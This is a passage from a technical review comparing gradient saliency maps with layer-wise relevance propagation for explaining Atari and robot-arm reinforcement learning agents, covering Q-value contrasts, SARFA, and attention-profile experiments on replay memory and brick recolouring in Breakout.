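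Recolouring the bricks is another possible check. *JAXtari* (2026), an easily modified version of the Atari games, has an option for this in Breakout. Darker bricks should weaken the activation of units that respond to the neighbouring column but leave the black gap unchanged. An agent trained on the normal colours might behave oddly on such frames, so it would be safer to train new agents on them as well.

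### What each map misses

The examples suggest the following blind spots. The entries for relevance maps assume the rules used for Atari, which are w² in the first layer and α1β0 in the layers above it.

| Information | Gradient map | Relevance map |
|---|---|---|
| A settled condition that the Q-value depends on | Can miss it | Can show it, if active units respond to it |
| Which way a change would move the Q-value | In the derivatives, but lost when the map drops their signs | Not shown |
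| Evidence against an action | Can mark it, but not as negative | Not shown |
| The direction in which the ball is moving | Lost when the frames are pooled | Lost when the frames are pooled |
| How the ball and paddle are placed relative to each other | Not shown | Not shown |

The difference between a condition that is already met and a possible change is quite clear in image classifiers. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares the two methods on a picture of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis gave high scores to the empty street, where adding something like a motorbike would have raised the score for "scooter", while LRP marked the scooter-like shapes already in the picture. The high gradients beside the ball in Breakout may well be the same effect.

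Samek and colleagues also disturbed the regions that each method ranked highest, and the classifier's score fell faster for LRP's regions. This suggests that, at least in photographs, relevance maps are better at finding the regions where a large change would lower the score. However, the example maps in that paper use a version of the αβ rule that keeps negative contributions, so the result does not show that α1β0 would perform as well.

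Relevance maps are less helpful for finding out which changes to the input would raise the agent's Q-value. Suppose the Q-value would rise if the paddle were slightly further to the right. The derivatives would tend to be positive on the dark pixels just right of the paddle and negative on the bright pixels at its left end. A gradient map that kept the signs could show that pattern. An α1β0 map can show that the paddle contributes, but not which way it should move.

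An α1β0 map also leaves out evidence against an action. In the cancellation example, half of what the network computes about the tunnel lowers the Q-value, and the map shows none of it. Samek and colleagues recommend keeping negative contributions partly so that contradicting evidence can appear as negative scores. The w² rule doesn't restore this evidence, because it only divides up the positive relevance that reaches the first layer.

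### Motion and relations between objects

In deep_q_rl, the four input frames are a fifteenth of a second apart and span a fifth of a second. Each frame combines two successive screenshots by taking the brighter value at every pixel, because some Atari games draw certain objects only on every other screen. So a moving ball can appear in as many as eight places in one input.

Both published maps merge the four frames into one. A ball that rises through heights 30, 34, 38 and 42 covers the same places as one that falls through 42, 38, 34 and 30. If the ball gets the same score in every frame, the merged maps are identical, even though one ball is heading for the bricks and the other is about to reach the paddle. In practice, the scores may differ between frames, but a viewer still cannot tell which bright spot is the latest.

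Separate maps for the four frames would keep this information, since both methods compute a score for every frame before merging them. In one illustration, Lapuschkin and colleagues coloured the input frames by age so that readers could follow the ball, and the same could be done for the scores. Separating the frames would help less with w² than with α1β0, because the w² rule splits a unit's relevance among the four frames according to its squared weights, wherever the ball is in each of them.

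Relations such as distance are harder to recover, because each score belongs to a single pixel and a relation involves at least two. For example, suppose two small networks each take one row of ball pixels and one row of paddle pixels. Network A has a unit for every column $c$ that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{ball}_c + \text{paddle}_c - 1)$, and it adds up the outputs. Network B takes half the sum of all the pixels. When the ball and paddle are both in column 3, each network outputs 1, and α1β0 gives the ball and the paddle 0.5 each. If the paddle moves one column to the side, network A's output drops to 0 and network B's stays at 1. The relevance maps for the original frame are identical, even though only network A's output depends on whether the paddle is under the ball.

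Network A's gradient map marks only column 3, and network B's marks every column equally, but a viewer would still have to guess that network A's output depends on whether the two objects line up. Second derivatives would not show such relations either. They measure how one pixel changes the effect of another, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

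Montavon and colleagues leave out the terms of their expansion that involve several pixels at once because these are harder to divide among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues say that neither their work nor earlier work deals with interactions between inputs. They also show that there may be no single right way to share the credit, and they call the choice somewhat subjective. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, whereas another established method gives each input half. A tunnel poses a similar problem because it is worth little unless the ball also reaches it.

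*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the broader objection that heatmaps explain a decision from the current state alone and ignore the agent's plan, its current goal and outside events. This is only partly fair for a DQN, because the network has no memory beyond its four frames, so any plan can affect its decisions only through what those frames show. But digging a tunnel takes many moves, and a map of one moment can at most show that something at the edge of the wall supports the current Q-value.

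## Does the map explain the chosen action or the value of the situation?

A map of the best action's Q-value mostly explains why the predicted score is high. The agent's choice of action depends on small differences between Q-values, and a map of a single Q-value mixes those differences with everything the actions have in common. Both sensitivity analysis and LRP have this problem, but it is easier to correct in a gradient map.

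### How little of a Q-value separates the actions

Wang and colleagues define the advantage of an action as its Q-value minus the value of the state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

A Q-value is the sum of a state value, which is the same for every action, and an advantage, which depends on the action. The agent compares Q-values within one state, so only the advantages affect its choice.

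Suppose a Breakout network assigns Q-values of 10.0 to moving left, 10.1 to staying put and 10.2 to moving right. These differ by 2% on the measure $(q_{max} - q_{min})/q_{max}$, which Lapuschkin and colleagues plotted over a game. An LRP map of the best action divides its Q-value of 10.2 among the pixels. Moving left has a Q-value of 10.0, so only 0.2 of that total is the advantage of moving right over moving left.

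Q-values are often this close together because each one estimates the return from making one move and then playing normally, and the agent can usually correct one bad move with the next. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues report an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best actions, roughly 0.3% of the average state value of about 15.

Suppose the ball contributes 3.0 points to the Q-value for moving right and 2.8 to the Q-value for moving left. It would then be bright on the map, mostly because of the 2.8 points it contributes to both. The decisive 0.2-point difference is part of the same bright area, so nobody can find it by looking for faint spots.

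The proportions change when a falling ball is about to reach the paddle, because a wrong move can then lose a turn. The paddle received strong relevance only around these moments, which is consistent with it influencing the choice of move. The timing doesn't prove this, because the expected score also depends on whether the paddle can reach the ball.

### What relevance on the tunnel explains

Lapuschkin and colleagues present their maps as explanations of how the network chooses an action. The relevance on the tunnel may instead explain why the network predicts a high score. The bright area above the wall supports this interpretation, because it persists while the ball is bouncing there and the agent has nothing to do.

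When an agent has separate outputs for value and action, the maps for the two outputs can differ. Greydanus and colleagues made perturbation maps of an actor-critic agent at several stages of training on Breakout. Over training, the critic's map came to highlight the upper left corner of the wall, while the actor's map came to highlight the ball and paddle. During one game, the critic's map was fairly dark until the agent began a tunnel. Within 20 frames, the far left of the wall became bright on the map, and it stayed bright for the next 70 frames.

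Rosynski and colleagues saw a similar division in a dueling network. The value stream responded more strongly to the place where the ball breaks through, and the advantage stream responded slightly more strongly to the paddle. However, they used guided backpropagation, whose scores are not true derivatives, and showed only one moment. These agents also differ from the DQNs that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, so the evidence is only suggestive.

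A direct test would put the missing bricks back, run the DQN again and compare all its Q-values. The table gives two invented outcomes.

| Frame | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with tunnel | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Refilled, if the tunnel affects only the value | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Refilled, if the tunnel also affects the choice | 8.2 | 8.1 | 8.0 |

In both refilled frames, the Q-value for moving right drops by about two points, so measuring that Q-value alone would not show whether the heatmap explains the chosen action or the value of the situation. The test works best on frames in which the ball is approaching the paddle and the agent can still choose the angle of its shot. Experimenters could also move the tunnel sideways, as in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, and check whether the preferred move changes along with the heatmap.

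A tunnel that affects the value of the current state but not the choice of action could still have shaped the agent's behaviour during training. The training target for each move includes the highest Q-value in the next state, so a high value for open tunnels gradually raises the Q-values of earlier moves that lead to them. The agent could learn in this way to aim at the edge of the wall.

### Subtracting one action from another

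To explain why the agent moves right and not left, one can explain the difference between the two Q-values. For gradients this is simple, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\big(Q_{right} - Q_{left}\big) = \nabla_x Q_{right} - \nabla_x Q_{left}$$

If brightening a pixel would raise both Q-values equally, the pixel scores zero. The gradients of the two Q-values have to be subtracted before the four frames are merged, because merging uses the ℓ2 norm, which discards the signs. Subtracting the two merged maps instead would give a different and misleading result.

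LRP with the α1β0 rule does not allow this shortcut. Suppose the last hidden layer has one unit for the tunnel ($t$), one for the ball ($b$) and one for the paddle ($p$), each with an output of 1, and

$$Q_{right} = 9t + 1.2b = 10.2, \qquad Q_{left} = 9t + 1.2b - 0.2p = 10.0$$

Only the paddle separates the two moves, because its position counts against moving left.

| Map | Tunnel | Ball | Paddle | Total |
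|---|---|---|---|---|
| α1β0 for $Q_{right}$ | 9.00 | 1.20 | 0 | 10.2 |
| α1β0 for $Q_{left}$ | 8.82 | 1.18 | 0 | 10.0 |
| First map minus second | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 |
| α1β0 for $Q_{right} - Q_{left}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For moving left, the α1β0 rule leaves out the paddle's −0.2 and scales down the other two scores so that they add up to 10.0. Subtracting the maps then gives the tunnel 88% of the difference, although the tunnel contributes equally to both moves. The total is correct, so checking conservation would not reveal the mistake.

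The remedy is to replace the output layer, before the backward pass, with a single unit whose weights and bias are those for moving right minus those for moving left. This unit computes $Q_{right} - Q_{left}$ exactly, and LRP then assigns all 0.2 points to the paddle. Subtracting the average over all actions instead would compare moving right with the average move.

Contrasting the actions at the output solves only part of the problem. The α1β0 rule still omits any evidence that favours moving left, and it distributes relevance through the lower layers as before. If a hidden unit responds to both the paddle and the wall, the rule passes relevance to both, even if only the paddle's position affects the choice.

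In image classifiers, LRP maps for different classes can be very similar when they are not contrasted with one another. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied LRP to three well-known classifiers, using the box rule in the first layer and the equivalent of α1β0 in the layers above. For each image, they drew maps for the three most likely classes and one map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The maps were almost identical. Gu and colleagues explain that the same hidden units are active whichever class is chosen, and that these units largely determine which pixels receive relevance. If the same holds for a DQN, the relevance map for moving left would look much like the one for moving right.

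Contrastive LRP draws a second map for an artificial opposite of the class, made either by reversing the signs of the class's last-layer weights or by dividing the class's score evenly among all the other classes. It then subtracts the second map from the first and keeps only the positive scores. Both maps start from the same total, so the difference adds up to zero before the negative scores are dropped. The remaining scores can show where the two maps differ, but they are no longer in points of reward.

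The subtraction can also make the final map highlight the wrong input. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes a small network in which this happens because the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of a hidden unit that should have kept it.

Recent work on agents does not always contrast the actions. Beylier and colleagues compute LRP maps from the hidden units that account for at least 90% of the relevance in the last hidden layer. This is a reasonable way to find what supports the output as a whole, but if a DQN's Q-values differ by only 2%, the units that determine which action has the highest Q-value could be among those left out.

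### Networks that output probabilities

An actor network computes a score for each action, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$, its probability is

$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{z_b}}$$

With only two actions, $a$ and $b$, the gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla_x \pi_a = \pi_a(1 - \pi_a)\,\big(\nabla_x z_a - \nabla_x z_b\big)$$

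The last factor contrasts the actions, as an explanation of a choice should, but the factor in front of it shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. It is 0.25 when both actions are equally likely and 0.0099 when the agent is 99% sure, and it falls roughly tenfold with each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%). A confident agent's gradient map is therefore nearly black, even if its choice depends heavily on the ball.

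Researchers usually avoid the problem by explaining the logits. Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper perturbation maps than probabilities did. But a single logit has a weakness similar to that of a single Q-value. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a logit can depend on parts of the frame that have no influence on the choice. The difference between two logits avoids both faults:

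$$z_a - z_b = \log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}$$

It does not flatten out as the agent becomes certain, and anything added equally to both logits cancels.

### Separate maps for value and advantage

The dueling network of Wang and colleagues combines its value and advantage streams as

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The network subtracts the average because a plain sum would not determine the two parts. One could add 5 to the value and take 5 from every advantage without changing any Q-value.

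Wang and colleagues mapped $|\nabla_s V|$ for the value stream and $|\nabla_s A|$ for the best action in the advantage stream. In Enduro, the value stream responded to the road, while the advantage stream responded mainly to a car immediately ahead. These maps clearly illustrate the difference between explaining a situation's value and explaining the chosen action, because the road affects the expected score even when it is empty and steering hardly matters.

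The advantage map has a flaw if it uses the stream's output before the average is subtracted, as the formula suggests. The stream could add the same quantity, such as one that depends on the score display, to all its advantages. The subtraction would remove this quantity from the Q-values, but the map would still show it. The dark advantage map on the empty road suggests this was not a large problem in Enduro.

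Subtracting the average Q-value across actions from $Q(s,a)$ cancels the state value, so a gradient map of the difference shows what affects the action's advantage rather than the value of the situation. An investigator can compute this gradient for any DQN, even one without a dueling architecture.

Dividing each map by its own maximum makes an advantage map that explains 0.1 points look as bright as a value map that explains 10 points. Rosynski and colleagues found that scaling the gradients over a whole video, rather than frame by frame, best showed the differences between the value and advantage streams.

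### More than zero, or more than what?

An LRP map of a Q-value also contains a hidden comparison with zero. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, examine this issue for networks that predict quantities such as prices or ages. For a classifier, zero is often the boundary between two answers, so it is a natural point of comparison. For a continuous output, they argue, the user should choose a reference value $\tilde{y}$ and explain

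$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde{y}$$

For example, an auction might receive bids of 1,100 and 900, with the higher bid setting the price. Relative to a price of zero, each bidder deserves roughly half the credit. But if the seller would not have accepted less than 1,000, only the higher bidder contributed to the 100 above that minimum.

Subtracting 1,000 from the network's output constant is not enough, because LRP would produce essentially the same map with a different unexplained remainder. Letzgus and colleagues propose two alternatives. One is to retrain the network to predict $g$. The other is to rewrite its last two layers so that large activations absorb most of the reference value and smaller ones stand out. For the auction, a network can compute the higher bid from one unit for the sum of the bids and two for their differences:

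$$\max(P_1,P_2) = \tfrac12(P_1+P_2)^+ + \tfrac12(P_1-P_2)^+ + \tfrac12(P_2-P_1)^+$$

The sum unit initially accounts for 1,000 of the 1,100. After rewriting, it accounts for 50 of the remaining 100. The second bidder still gets some credit, but far less than before.

On five small datasets, Letzgus and colleagues compared the results with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. Rewriting reduced the error by more than 22% compared with scaling down the original LRP scores, and retraining reduced it by 17%. They also applied the rewriting method to a network that estimates age from photographs. For a 96-year-old, the whole face contributed when the reference age was 10, but mainly the area around the eyes contributed when it was 80.

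A DQN's last two layers have the form that the rewriting method needs, so one could ask why a state is worth 10.2 points rather than, say, the game's average of 6. The tunnel might be a good answer. But setting the reference to 10.0, the Q-value for moving left, would not explain the choice of action, because 10.0 is a constant while $Q_{left}$ changes with the frame. Only subtracting the whole function $Q_{left}$ removes the contribution that the tunnel makes to both actions' values.

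### SARFA

Perturbation maps can target the choice of action too. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, propose a method called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which needs only the agent's Q-values. It changes one feature of the state $s$, such as a chess piece or a patch of pixels, to get a new state $s'$. It then applies the softmax function to the Q-values and measures how much the share of the chosen action $\hat{a}$ falls:

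$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a}), \qquad P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

Puri and colleagues measure the specificity of a feature's effect with $\Delta p$, the drop in the chosen action's probability, computed as a softmax over the Q-values, when the feature is removed. If removing the tunnel in Breakout lowers every Q-value by two points, the softmax probabilities stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero.

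The relevance term (unrelated to LRP's relevance scores) reduces the score of features that reshuffle the other actions. SARFA computes the softmax again without the chosen action, which gives a distribution $P_{rem}$ over the rest. It measures the change in this distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero if nothing changes, and combines the two terms by their harmonic mean:

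$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The final score $S$ is low if either term is low. In one chess position, the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen would change the value of every move, but that queen plays no part in the trap, so $\Delta p$ is low. Removing a certain black pawn would make a different bishop move more attractive, so $K$ is low. Earlier perturbation methods highlighted White's queen and this pawn, but SARFA did not.

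Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 experienced players, with or without a map of the solution:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Fall in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The players did worse with either of the older maps than with none. (In the paper's text, Puri and colleagues call the last method marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures.) SARFA's maps also best matched the pieces that three strong players marked as important in 100 puzzles. Both tests show that the maps direct people to pieces that matter for the right move, which is slightly different from showing what Stockfish's calculation depended on. For Atari, Puri and colleagues offer only example pictures, in which SARFA's maps are more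 focused.

SARFA's scores depend on the unit of reward because it uses a softmax, which is a weakness when agents learn from game scores. Suppose again that the Q-values are 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, and that hiding the ball makes them all 10.0. The ball's SARFA score is then about 0.07. If every reward were ten times larger, the Q-values would be 100, 101 and 102, and the same test would give about 0.48. The agent would make the same moves in both cases, so SARFA scores are not comparable between games with different scoring.

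Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, say that researchers explaining an agent's decisions often ignore the double meaning of Q-values, which reflect both the value of the situation and how the action compares with the alternatives. They tested the maps separately against the Q-value and against the Q-value minus the average over all actions, and different methods did best on each. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods frequently highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. The score helps show how well the game is going, but a player does not need it to choose a direction. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide which meaning they want to explain before choosing a method.

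## Do the differences hold for other agents and games?

In other games too, LRP puts more of its scores on objects than gradients do, but gradient maps can reveal more about how an agent plays than the 2019 Breakout study suggested. The evidence for both points comes mainly from Beylier and colleagues, none of whom worked on the earlier study. They trained agents on four Atari games, three versions of a custom Pong and two tasks with a simulated human arm. They relied mainly on relevance maps and repeated key results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps.

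### Attention profiles

An attention profile gives each object's share of the scores in a set of heatmaps. The researchers call these shares "attention," but the networks contain no attention modules. For each game, the researchers chose 50 inputs in which every object was visible and none overlapped. They added up the scores on each object's pixels and averaged the sums over the 50 inputs. They used the same inputs for every agent at every stage of training.

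The LRP version uses the same rules as the 2019 study, w² in the first layer and α1β0 above it, but works in two stages. The first stage passes the network's output back to the last hidden layer, which has 512 units, and keeps the most relevant units that together hold at least 90% of the relevance. The second stage makes a separate map for each of these units by starting with a relevance of 1 at that unit and passing it down to the pixels. If $S$ is the set of units kept, $R_k$ the relevance of unit $k$ and $R_p^{(k)}$ the score of pixel $p$ in that unit's map, then object $o$ gets

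$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs. Suppose that two units remain, with relevances of 6 and 3. The first unit's map has half its relevance on the ball and the second has a third. The ball's score is then $6 \times \tfrac12 + 3 \times \tfrac13 = 4$.

Each map therefore explains a hidden unit, not a Q-value. For LRP, this makes less difference than it seems, because the weights $R_k$ depend on the network's output. LRP passes relevance down in fixed fractions, so sending 6 and 3 down together would also give the ball 4. The LRP profile is close to what an ordinary relevance map of the network's whole output would show if the least relevant units were left out, and it still doesn't single out the chosen action.

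For the other three methods, Beylier and colleagues measured how the hidden layer responds to each pixel, without weighting the units by their effect on the output. A unit that reacts to the background but doesn't influence any action therefore counts fully in the gradient profile and not at all in the LRP profile. This gives LRP an advantage unrelated to how it treats the layers below.

### Objects and background in Pong

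The custom Pong has three versions. One is the standard game, and another adds a second ball that gives no reward. In the third, the agent gains a point for hitting the second ball and loses one for missing it. The researchers trained 50 agents on each version with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and measured how much of each method's map fell on the background.

Of the methods Beylier and colleagues compared, LRP put the largest share of its scores on objects. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps each put more than 60% of their scores on the background. This agrees with what Lapuschkin and colleagues saw in Breakout and extends their result to SmoothGrad, which they had not tested. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, but this did not raise the share on objects to LRP's level, although Beylier and colleagues used only 20 copies per map.

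The 60% figure sounds worse than it is, because Pong's objects are small. If they covered 5% of the frame, a map that spread relevance evenly would put 95% of it on the background. A map with 60% on the background would have 40% on the objects, which is 8 times their share of the frame, or a relative relevance of 8.

The researchers also labelled the objects in this game by colour, with no margin, so a high score one pixel away from the ball counts as background. The 2019 study allowed a margin of two pixels on every side, which turns a ball of 2 × 2 pixels into a region of 6 × 6, nine times the area. The stricter labels hurt gradient maps more because the peaks in these maps tend to lie beside the ball.

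Perturbation maps are also at a disadvantage because blurring one point blurs its surroundings too. Beylier and colleagues adapted the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, using a mask with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. A mask centred 5 pixels from the ball still blurs the ball at about 60% of full strength, so the background around the ball gets high scores even if the network depends only on the ball. LRP's w² rule did better even though it also spreads scores up to 7 pixels beyond the object.

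The three other methods also gave the display of the agent's own score a larger share than LRP did. The researchers suspect spill-over from the agent's paddle. The display is at the top wall, so when the paddle moves near it, a less sharp map can put some of the paddle's share on the digits. If they are right, the difference should disappear in frames where the paddle is low, but they do not report checking this. Their explanation fits Pong better than Breakout, where Zahavy and colleagues found large gradients on the score digits although the paddle never leaves the bottom of the screen.

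Although the four methods had different background shares, all of them scored the first ball higher for agents trained with an unrewarded second ball, and the second ball higher for agents rewarded for hitting it. The difference was clearest with LRP.

The researchers then tested 20 trained agents for each version in 100 trials where the agents could reach only one of the two balls. The agents most often went for the ball with the larger share in their profile. Agents that had never earned anything from the second ball still sometimes played it, and their relevance maps had given it some weight. Swapping the colours of the balls did not change the agents' preferences.

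The opponent's paddle follows the first ball, so the agent can infer that ball's position from the paddle, as in ordinary Pong. A low share for the first ball therefore does not prove that the agent ignores where it is.

### Bricks in Breakout

For the Atari games, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN learn action values from a replay memory, but QR-DQN predicts a range of possible returns instead of only the average. A2C and PPO are actor-critic algorithms that learn from newly collected play. All four used the same network up to the last hidden layer. In A2C and PPO, the actor and critic share that layer, so their profiles mix influences on the choice of action and on the value estimate.

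Early in training on Breakout, the shares of the bricks and the score display fell for every algorithm, and those of the ball and paddle rose, before the agents' scores noticeably improved. Lapuschkin and colleagues had seen the same early rise of the ball and paddle in their DQNs. Later in training, the bricks' share climbed back to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO.

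Skill alone did not explain this difference, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached roughly 400 points, while DQN levelled off at about 200. The algorithms' profiles also differed in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The four games scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 (the algorithms' profiles are indistinguishable) to 1 (completely separate).

To find out whether the bricks' share reflected how the agents played, the researchers recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in average reward:

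$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{recoloured}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

An agent whose average score falls from 400 to 20 when the bricks are recoloured has a $\Delta r$ of −0.95. During training, $\Delta r$ approached −1 (almost complete failure) for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which cover about as many pixels as the bricks. This had no measurable effect on any algorithm, so the number of altered pixels cannot explain the failures.

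The 60% share is easy to misread because it excludes the background, and because the wall of bricks is much larger than any other object. For example, if the wall covered 1,000 pixels and got 60%, while the ball covered 4 pixels and got 20%, each brick pixel would average 0.06% and each ball pixel 5%. The comparison between algorithms is safer because every agent was judged on the same frames with the same labels.

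### The effect of replay memory

Beylier and colleagues suspected that the replay memory caused the emphasis on bricks. An agent with one can learn from the same rare, informative event many times, so it may come to depend on the arrangement of bricks that happened to be on the screen at the time. A2C and PPO don't reuse old experience in this way.

They tested this idea by training DQN and QR-DQN with memories of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million entries, with three agents per setting. The bricks' share was as low as about 25% with the small memories, close to the level in A2C and PPO, and rose to about 60% with the two large ones. DQN agents with small memories also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, so something else probably contributes to its dependence on the bricks.

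This is stronger evidence than the difference between algorithms alone, because the researchers changed one setting and both the map and the behaviour changed with it. It doesn't establish that rare events are the reason, because a small memory also makes the training data more recent and less varied, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. In the 2019 study, memory size also affected when relevance on the tunnel rose and how concentrated it became.

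### Does this contradict the tunnel result?

Beylier and colleagues repeated the Breakout profiles with the three other methods, training five agents per algorithm for each method. All the methods, including plain gradients, showed the strong emphasis on bricks in DQN and QR-DQN. The recolouring test therefore cannot show which kind of map is better, but it shows that a gradient profile can correctly identify something the agent depends on.

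That makes the 2019 conclusion too broad. Lapuschkin and colleagues had argued that gradients cannot indicate game elements that are important to the network in themselves, because the tunnel did not show up in their gradient maps. Bricks are important to a DQN in this sense, and gradient maps did register them once the researchers summed the scores for each object and tracked them through training. A single noisy map might not have made this clear, since so much of its total score falls on the background.

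However, this does not show that gradients would also have picked up the tunnel. Lapuschkin and colleagues had averaged the gradients over each object and followed them through training too, but the gradient curve for the tunnel did not respond, so aggregation cannot explain the difference between the two results.

One difference is the feature itself, since bricks are bright and cover a large area, whereas a tunnel is a narrow black gap. Beylier and colleagues did not measure the tunnel separately. They labelled static objects by fixed position, so their brick label may cover the whole wall even where bricks are gone, in which case scores on an open tunnel would count towards the bricks. Tunnels were probably uncommon in their frames, since they drew half of the original pool from untrained agents.

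The other difference is whether the gradient explains the Q-value or a hidden layer. In the saturation example, the Q-value has no gradient once two bricks are gone, because the signals from the two hidden units cancel, but each unit still has a gradient of 1 on its own. A gradient map of the hidden layer avoids any cancellation in the final step to the output, so it would mark the cleared bricks that a gradient map of the Q-value would leave dark.

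The same shortcut can create false positives. In the cancellation example, the tunnel has no effect on the Q-value, but two hidden units respond to it strongly. A hidden-layer gradient map would therefore mark the tunnel, just as α1β0 does. Gradient and relevance profiles may agree better in this study partly because the gradient profiles no longer depend on how the output layer combines its inputs.

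A fairly easy experiment could identify which difference is responsible. With a single set of trained DQNs, one could mark the tunnel and the remaining bricks as separate objects and compute gradient profiles for both the hidden layer and the best action's Q-value. If the tunnel appeared only in the hidden-layer profile, the original finding would still hold for Q-values, and cancellation in the last step would be the likely cause.

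### Where the methods disagreed

The four methods mostly agreed on how an object's share changed during training but agreed less on how large it was. In A2C and PPO agents playing Breakout, SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share than the other three methods did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that scores belonging to the ball or the score display spread into the brick area and that averaging then amplified them. Someone who had used only SmoothGrad would have overestimated how much A2C and PPO depend on the bricks.

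Gradients gave a less certain result in one of the arm tasks. A PPO agent controls the muscles of a simulated arm and must press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a display. It receives images and proprioceptive data, such as joint angles. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied heavily on the joint data, much as a person might type without looking at the keys. The researchers therefore trained other agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 centimetres.

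With LRP, the buttons had a significantly larger share in the agents trained on moving buttons (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group). Gradient maps also showed a larger average share, but the researchers call that test inconclusive because p was above 0.01. The LRP result only just passes the same threshold, so the two methods may agree more than these test results suggest. The agents trained on fixed buttons also scored much higher, averaging 76.4 compared with −4.5 for those trained on moving buttons, so part of the difference between their maps could come from how well they had learned.

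This comparison also used a different version of LRP. Because the network's inputs and hidden activations can be negative, the researchers kept negative contributions by using the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, where the β term is subtracted. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about α1β0.

Object size is a further problem. Beylier and colleagues used LRP on Pong agents and doubled the size of the ball while leaving the paddles alone. The ball's share of the relevance was already much larger before training. An untrained network has not learned to value the ball, so the increase must come from the ball's larger image and the way LRP handles it. During training, the paddles' share fell, whereas in the normal game it rose slightly. The agents also learned in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million, which suggests that they had found an easier way to play.

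Changing the ball's speed is a cleaner test because it doesn't change how objects look in any one frame. With a faster ball and an equally slow paddle, the share of the agent's own paddle rose above that of the opponent's. The researchers think this reflects a smaller margin for error, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate effects of the measurement from changes in strategy. They ran these tests only with LRP, so it is unknown whether gradient profiles are more or less sensitive to size.

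### Robot arms

Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, come close to a direct comparison outside games. Their robot arms choose motor torques from a camera image and readings of the arm's position and velocity. They applied three methods: the z⁺ rule, which is much the same as α1β0; another relevance rule that also tracks less influential inputs; and guided backpropagation. They then added up each method's scores for the image and for the arm's own readings. The results were roughly as follows:

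| Task | Image | Arm readings |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target, simulated | 20% | 80% |
| Inserting a peg, simulated | 60% | 40% |
| Opening a door, simulated | 30% | 70% |
| Reaching a target, real robot | 35% | 65% |

The three methods broadly agreed on these proportions, with slight differences for the peg task. They also agreed on how the shares changed during a movement. The image's share was high at the start, when the network had to locate the target, and then fell sharply as the arm's position became more informative.

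This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks about how gradients compare with LRP. Kim and Choi did not test plain gradients. They tested guided backpropagation and, to make the comparison fair, multiplied its scores by the input, which brings the method closer to LRP. Two methods can also agree on the image's total share while marking different pixels within it.

Their heatmaps, drawn with the z⁺ rule, cast doubt on object alignment as a measure of quality. Many high relevance scores fell on places unrelated to the task, such as a spot on top of the desk. This became more common as the tasks got harder, yet the robots still succeeded. If the network used these places as landmarks, a map with all its relevance on the arm and target would look better but misrepresent what the network relied on. The Pong comparison has the same weakness, because nobody knows how much of the background the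 agents used.

The positive-only rule is also limited for robot arms, where a motor torque can be negative. Positive and negative relevance can then cancel in the last hidden layer. Kim and Choi solve this by reversing the signs of the weights that lead to a negative output, so that LRP explains the size of the torque and not its direction. The problem can also arise in games, since an agent that is losing at Pong should have negative Q-values.

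### Driving and other tasks

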